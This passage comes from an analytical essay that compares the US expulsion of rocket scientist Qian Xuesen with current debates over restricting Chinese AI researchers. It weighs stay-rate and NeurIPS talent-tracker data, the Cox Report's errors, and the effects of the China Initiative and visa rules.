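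Qian seems to have contributed mainly as an organiser and adviser. In February 1956 he sent the leadership a plan for organising research, design and production, and Zhou Enlai chaired a meeting on it within a month (Erickson 2014, *China's space development history*). Qian helped persuade the leadership to put missiles ahead of aircraft, which made sense because China's bomber could not reach Moscow or Washington. Li Jin, who worked under him, recalled that Qian "got us the funding" and that Mao and Zhou listened to him.

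Erickson also credits Qian with bringing American methods to China, including a technique for scheduling large projects that the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile. But the Navy developed that technique in the late 1950s, after Qian had left, so he must have learned about it in China rather than brought it with him.

Soviet help was more tangible. Moscow supplied the R-2, an improved descendant of the German V-2 rocket, along with blueprints and advisers to help China copy it. In September 1957 Qian led the Chinese side in technical talks about the transfer. According to a Wilson Center commentary on the records, his American experience let him ask about the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet programmes. The Soviet advisers left in August 1960, after the two governments fell out. The Chinese copy hit its target that November, according to Our China Story's *5 November 1960*. It became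 the Dongfeng-1, China's first home-built ballistic missile.

Qian also had many Chinese colleagues. Erickson counts a hundred other Western-trained specialists who returned at about the same time. Mao had approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, nine months before Qian arrived, and Qian does not appear to have played a decisive part in it. Senior leaders, above all Marshal Nie Rongzhen, protected the missile programme from the political upheavals of the 1960s, while China's aircraft industry, which had no such protection, did badly.

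These causes are hard to separate, because Qian helped persuade the state to give missiles priority. China would probably have built its copy of the R-2 at about the same time without him. He probably mattered more after 1960, when China's engineers had to carry on alone. Even that is uncertain, since his biographer Iris Chang admitted that little is known about his work on particular missiles. Ten years looks too high, but the argument for openness doesn't depend on that figure. If expelling Qian brought China's missiles forward by even two years, the United States helped a rival and got nothing in return.

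Day cites an Aviation Week article reporting that for several decades China aimed the missiles Qian helped develop mainly at the Soviet Union, which had done the most to arm China. The United States therefore benefited from the work of a man it had expelled, which is awkward for both sides of the debate.

### The Cox Report

The comparison would be much weaker if Qian had been a spy, because the government would have been right to suspect him. The best-known official source for the claim that Qian spied is the Cox Report of 1999, from a House committee led by the California Republican Christopher Cox. The report states that the allegations of spying "are presumed to be true" and that Qian had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental missile.

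The second claim is impossible. Day found that the Air Force awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, a month after Qian sailed. Qian had also lost his security clearance in 1950. The mistake reached congressional staff from military intelligence, although Day suspected that careless staff had made it up. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, reports that a declassified Defense Intelligence Agency briefing from 1998 made the same claim. A former CIA analyst told him that Qian had become "a convenient boogeyman" and that nobody had checked the facts. Journalists repeated the error too, as in TIME's *The Next Cold War*.

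Chang, whose biography the Cox Report cited, objected that the report had misused her research, and said that the government had found no convincing evidence that Qian was a communist or a spy. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University (1999) criticised the whole document for factual errors and misused evidence. None of this proves that Qian was innocent, and Chang had not seen his complete FBI file. But a presumption of guilt that rests partly on a missile he could not have worked on deserves very little weight. The case for restriction does not need that presumption. If training itself transfers capability, Qian is a better example if he was innocent, because the transfer then required no spying.

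### The scientists who stayed

Qian was one of many Chinese scientists whom the US government kept from leaving. After the Korean War began in 1950, the Justice Department stopped Chinese students and scholars in science and engineering at ports and airports, and sometimes had their tickets cancelled. About a hundred still could not leave in 1955.

They were among roughly 5,000 Chinese students and scientists, described by the historian Zuoyue Wang, who were in the United States after the Communist victory of 1949. Hundreds went back to China, and the rest stayed and became part of American science. People who tell only Qian's story are picking the worst outcome out of thousands. Even in the McCarthy years, official suspicion did not drive most Chinese scientists away, although the government had made it impossible for some of them to leave. The same numbers also weaken Moore's side of the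 argument, because a ban on Chinese students in the 1930s and 1940s would have kept out the thousands who stayed as well as the hundreds who left.

The physicist Chien-Shiung Wu was one of those who stayed. She and Qian knew each other in California, and he filmed her wedding in 1942. She worked on the Manhattan Project, joined Columbia University, and later led the experiment that confirmed the theory for which two male colleagues won the 1957 Nobel Prize. In 1975 she became the first woman to lead the American Physical Society. Her father had urged her not to return to China under the Communists. Her career and Qian's surely diverged partly because the government accused him and left her alone. But she also lacked the left-wing friends who got Qian into trouble, so comparing the two can't show how much the government's treatment alone mattered.

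### Rocketry in 1955 and AI now

The most serious objection to the comparison is that China no longer needs someone like Qian, because it now has its own AI laboratories, universities and companies, and many experienced people to run them.

*Trump's Crackdown on Chinese Students Ignores a Startling New Reality*, a New York Times essay by Allen and Wong Leung (2025), describes how strong that base has become. Their teams at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranked universities by their most influential papers in 64 technologies, and China came first in 57. Tsinghua was in the top ten in 29 fields, compared with ten for MIT, and ranked first in three, including AI algorithms and hardware accelerators. The rankings count published papers, so they show little about unpublished work at American AI companies.

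Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, called it "absurd" to train researchers from a country that is trying to overtake America. Allen and Wong Leung reply to people like him that Chinese students can now get world-class research experience at home, and that barring them would only send more of them into a university system with increasingly close links to China's military. This weakens the case for restriction, since America can't withhold training that China already offers. It also weakens the comparison with Qian, because a country with so many strong researchers gains less from each extra one. The part of the comparison that still holds is mainly the loss to America.

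Much of what Qian knew in 1950 was secret, whereas AI researchers publish many of their methods, and companies in both countries release models that anyone can download and study. The House committee would answer that people still learn a lot by working in a laboratory, and it is probably right. But that is also a reason not to force researchers out. A researcher who has spent years training large models at an American company knows things that are not in any paper, and if she were forced out, her next employer would gain that knowledge.

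Qian was a full professor with fifteen years in the United States and a detailed knowledge of its missiles, while a typical applicant for a doctorate is in her early twenties and has not yet learned anything from an American laboratory. Refusing her a visa leaves China with the expertise it already had, whereas removing Qian added to it. Supporters of openness can reply that Qian was once such an applicant, and that nobody could have picked him out from the others. That is a good argument for admitting students, but it rests on his arrival in 1935, not his removal twenty years later. The closer parallels to his removal today are a doctoral student who loses her visa in her fifth year and a senior engineer who cannot renew hers.

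Such losses are more serious now than in Qian's day because an AI researcher who goes back to China can expect a well-paid job. During the Cultural Revolution, China wasted many of the scientists it had recovered. When Zhou Enlai boasted of the specialists China had won back, he named Yao Tongbin, a British-trained materials expert. A mob of Red Guards beat Yao to death in 1968. Qian survived those years on a list of people whom Zhou protected.

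## Where Chinese-origin AI researchers work, and whether restrictions move them

Admitting Chinese students strengthens the American lead over China if at least half of them stay, and far more than half of those in AI have stayed. But stay rates only cover people who came to the United States, and a growing share of China's best AI researchers now work in China.

Most studies of AI talent lack data on nationality, so they count researchers as Chinese-origin if their first degree is from China. That definition would include Qian, who graduated in Shanghai, and leave out a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio.

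### People already in the United States

In 2019 CSET published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which traced the careers of about 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. Around 90 percent of the foreign graduates took their first job in the United States, and more than 80 percent were still in the country five years later. The five-year figure was about 75 percent for Europeans and, as CSET noted later, 91 percent for Chinese graduates. The share who stayed for a first job was about the same in 2018 as in 2014, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

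CSET's data end just as the Justice Department was starting the China Initiative, so they describe the period before the worst of the suspicion. A government survey has more recent data but covers all of science and engineering. According to NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates between mid-2016 and mid-2019 were living in the United States in early 2023. For those who graduated five years earlier, the figure was 85 percent. In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten were still in the country after five years, so the rate has fallen slowly.

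The most direct evidence on AI comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They sampled 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and identified 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked or studied at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

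Those six years included Proclamation 10043, most of the China Initiative and a pandemic that nearly stopped flights between the two countries. Most of this group stayed, which suggests that official suspicion was not pushing out AI researchers the way it pushed out Qian. But the sample of 100 is small, and with ordinary sampling error the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Six of the 87 were still doctoral students or postdocs, who may not have decided where to settle.

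Of the rest, 40 were professors and 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at one of the seven largest technology firms. The newest AI teams also depend on people like them. 凤凰网 (2026), or Phoenix, a Chinese news site, cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

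CSET also found that fewer than a fifth of the graduates of all nationalities who left the United States went to China. But most Chinese-origin researchers who leave do go there, as ten of the thirteen that Sheehan and Zhuang counted did.

### New arrivals and the Global AI Talent Tracker

The 2019 sample came from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo created to measure where elite AI researchers come from and where they work. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of the papers it receives, so MacroPolo treats people whose papers are accepted as a sample of the best researchers. It records where each person earned a first degree, did graduate work and works now. Graduate students count as working where they study.

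MacroPolo tracked researchers at the 2019 conference in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) and at the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment, produced a third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, a far larger sample than before. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), they used the career histories that researchers had entered themselves on OpenReview, the site through which researchers submit papers.

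| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022, as first published | 2022, as Carnegie restated it | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| China's retention rate | 34–37% | not given | 57% | 69% |

The retention rate is the share of Chinese-origin researchers who now work in China. The 2019 range comes from counting researchers either by where they lived or by which country's institutions they belonged to.

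On Carnegie's restated figures, the American share fell by 12 points in three years, but it fell by only 8 if you start from the 2022 figure MacroPolo originally published. The 12-point fall is the safer comparison because it takes both years from the same edition, though these percentages are approximate.

China's rise from 27 to 41 percent looks like an exodus from America, but the arithmetic points elsewhere. In 2022, 46 percent of the sample was of Chinese origin, and 43 percent of that group worked outside China. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole sample that was Chinese-origin and abroad:

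- 2022: 46% × 43% ≈ 20%
- 2025: 57% × 31% ≈ 18%

This share hardly changed. But the number of papers the conference accepted more than doubled, from 2,671 to 5,823, so the number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad almost certainly rose. The fastest-growing group was Chinese-origin researchers in China, who went from about 26 percent of the sample to 39 percent and account for nearly all of China's gain.

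If China's retention rate had stayed at 57 percent, Chinese-origin researchers abroad would have made up about 25 percent of the 2025 sample instead of 18 percent, a difference of roughly 700 of the 10,280 people Carnegie traced. Some of these people probably returned to China, but Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up suggests that most never left, so a study of departures from America would miss them. Sheehan and Zhuang think that America is keeping the researchers it has but becoming somewhat less able to attract new ones.

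Chinese-origin researchers also explain only a small part of America's decline in the sample. KrASIA puts their share of the researchers working in the United States at 38 percent in 2022, and it rose by 4 points to about 42 percent in 2025. Their share of the whole sample fell from roughly 17 percent to 14 percent, which accounts for 3 of the 12 points the United States lost. (These figures are approximate because they combine two editions.) The other 9 points reflect slower growth among everybody else in the United States, which limits on Chinese students can't explain. One possible cause is that American AI companies have become more secretive and publish less. Google was the top institution in 2022, and Peking University is now.

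The most misquoted number in the new edition is "30 : 1", which means that there is one US-origin researcher in China for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States. Neither side of the ratio includes Chinese scientists who have gone home, such as a returnee with a first degree from Tsinghua. But IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it as one researcher making "the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America, which a reader would naturally take to include returnees. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) invites the same mistake by saying that one in China "made the opposite journey". The ratio shows that few Americans work in Chinese AI, which has no bearing on whether the United States is driving Chinese researchers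 out.

Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 is the accumulated result of decades of migration, not one year's arrivals. It matches the difference between the number of sampled researchers who work in the country and the number who took a first degree there.

### Suspicion, visas and other causes

The China Initiative is the closest thing to a test of whether harassment makes scientists leave. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the affiliations on their published papers. Departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began in 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. The researchers also surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom 61 percent had considered leaving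 the country and 45 percent were avoiding applying for federal grants.

But departures had been rising long before 2018. AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023) puts them at 900 in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. If the 75 percent increase runs from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. Departures would then have grown by about 7 percent a year before the initiative and 20 percent a year during it.

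That is a marked acceleration, and it fits the scientists' accounts of being afraid. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the prosecutions, because the pandemic began in the middle of the period, Chinese universities were recruiting hard, and the number of Chinese scientists in America who could leave had probably grown. Yu Xie, who led the study, said at a webinar reported by the South China Morning Post that the loss of talent to China was not new but had been especially marked since the initiative, which seems about right. The study also covers all of science. AI researchers may have had better reasons to stay than chemists did, because American technology companies were competing to hire them.

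The effect of visa rules is even harder to isolate. Carnegie offers two likely reasons that more Chinese researchers stay at home. China's AI industry has more jobs, and tighter visa rules make it harder to get into the United States. Ma says pay at Chinese AI companies is now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). He has since called for the repeal of Proclamation 10043. He may be right, but the tracker doesn't show how much of the change the proclamation caused.

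India is a useful comparison because neither the proclamation nor the China Initiative was aimed at Indians. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, nearly all Indian-origin researchers had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. Across all countries, the share of elite researchers working outside the country of their first degree fell from 55 to 42 percent over the same three years. Some of the rise in Chinese retention would therefore probably have happened without any rule directed at China. The pandemic is an obvious possible cause, at least for the years up to 2022.

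In 2020 MacroPolo calculated what would happen if the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every Chinese-origin researcher in its sample and they all went home. The United States would lose 29 percent of its top researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. No such expulsion took place, but by 2025 the American lead in the sample had disappeared, mostly because of China's universities and companies.

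These figures can't yet show much about the effects of the policies of 2025 and 2026. The scientists in the government's 2023 survey had finished their doctorates by mid-2019, so most of them must have come to America before 2015. Many authors at NeurIPS 2025 chose where to study years ago. A student who decided in 2025 not to study in America might first appear in the tracker in 2027 or 2028, as an author in Beijing. One who started an American doctorate that autumn will finish around 2030, and nobody will know until about 2035 whether she stayed for five years afterward.

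In September 2026 China introduced exit restrictions on people who violate its export controls. If officials use them to keep AI researchers from leaving, China's retention rate will go up for reasons unrelated to American visas.

### The few who go back

American-trained scientists who leave the country are not, on average, the best. This matters because losing even 10 researchers out of 100 could do serious damage if they were the best ten. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, linked about 800,000 American science and engineering doctorates to their holders' later publications and to patents. Among graduates who kept publishing, about 10 percent had left the country after five years and 25 percent after fifteen. In AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left after fifteen years. Graduates who stayed at least five years were somewhat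 more productive from the start, and patents cited their papers about 10 percent more often. Part of that advantage may come from being in America rather than from greater ability.

The same study gives a rough measure of what a country loses when a scientist moves. American patent owners make about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to work these scientists published before leaving, and 50 percent of those to their later work. The destination country's share rises from 2 percent to 10. Counting each departure as a complete loss to America and an equal gain for its rival therefore looks much too simple, at least for published science. It could be closer to the truth for unpublished know-how, which patent citations don't measure. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says her strategic worry about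 departures is the loss of "tacit knowledge", such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking.

There is better evidence that returnees help the people around them. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) describes a study of elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Three years after writing a paper with a returnee, scientists in China were doing work that scored about 15 percent higher on a citation-based measure. Strong scientists also became more likely to return than weak ones, though almost entirely in chemistry. The study doesn't cover AI, but if AI works the same way, a count of ten returnees understates what China gained.

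Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could establish, 145 had never held a post or studied outside China, and only 80 had any American affiliation. DeepSeek is near the front of the field, yet no American visa rule could have kept most of these researchers in America or sent them home.

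Johnston and Zegart place only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers in the group with purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience may be more common in DeepSeek's core team than among its other authors. They also report that 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but they are wrong to treat this as a failure of American retention. They chose people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so naturally most of them live in China, and a study of Google's authors would find the opposite.

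The closest present-day match for Qian is Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Like Qian, he trained at a top American university and then gave China something it badly wanted. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. After returning to China, he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models, which many American start-ups now build on, are among the best that anyone can download.

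The resemblance is weaker on the most important point, why Yang left. Sheehan and Zhuang mention no accusation, investigation or visa refusal, and he doesn't seem to have publicly blamed American policy. Opportunity more likely explains his departure. A Financial Times writer argues in CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better prospects at home than in Silicon Valley.

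American immigration law may still play a part in decisions like his. CSET noted in 2019 that the United States had no suitable visa for foreign graduates who wanted to start AI companies. Fewer than 20 percent of the foreign graduates who went into the private sector worked at small companies, compared with more than 40 percent of American graduates. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two of the ten returnees had founded start-ups, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. Those numbers are far too small to prove anything, but founders may be a good group to study.

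He Kaiming's career alone could suggest either that top Chinese AI researchers do their best work in China or that they leave for the United States. He studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a neural network design. The paper describing it is the most cited of this century, by Nature's count. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.
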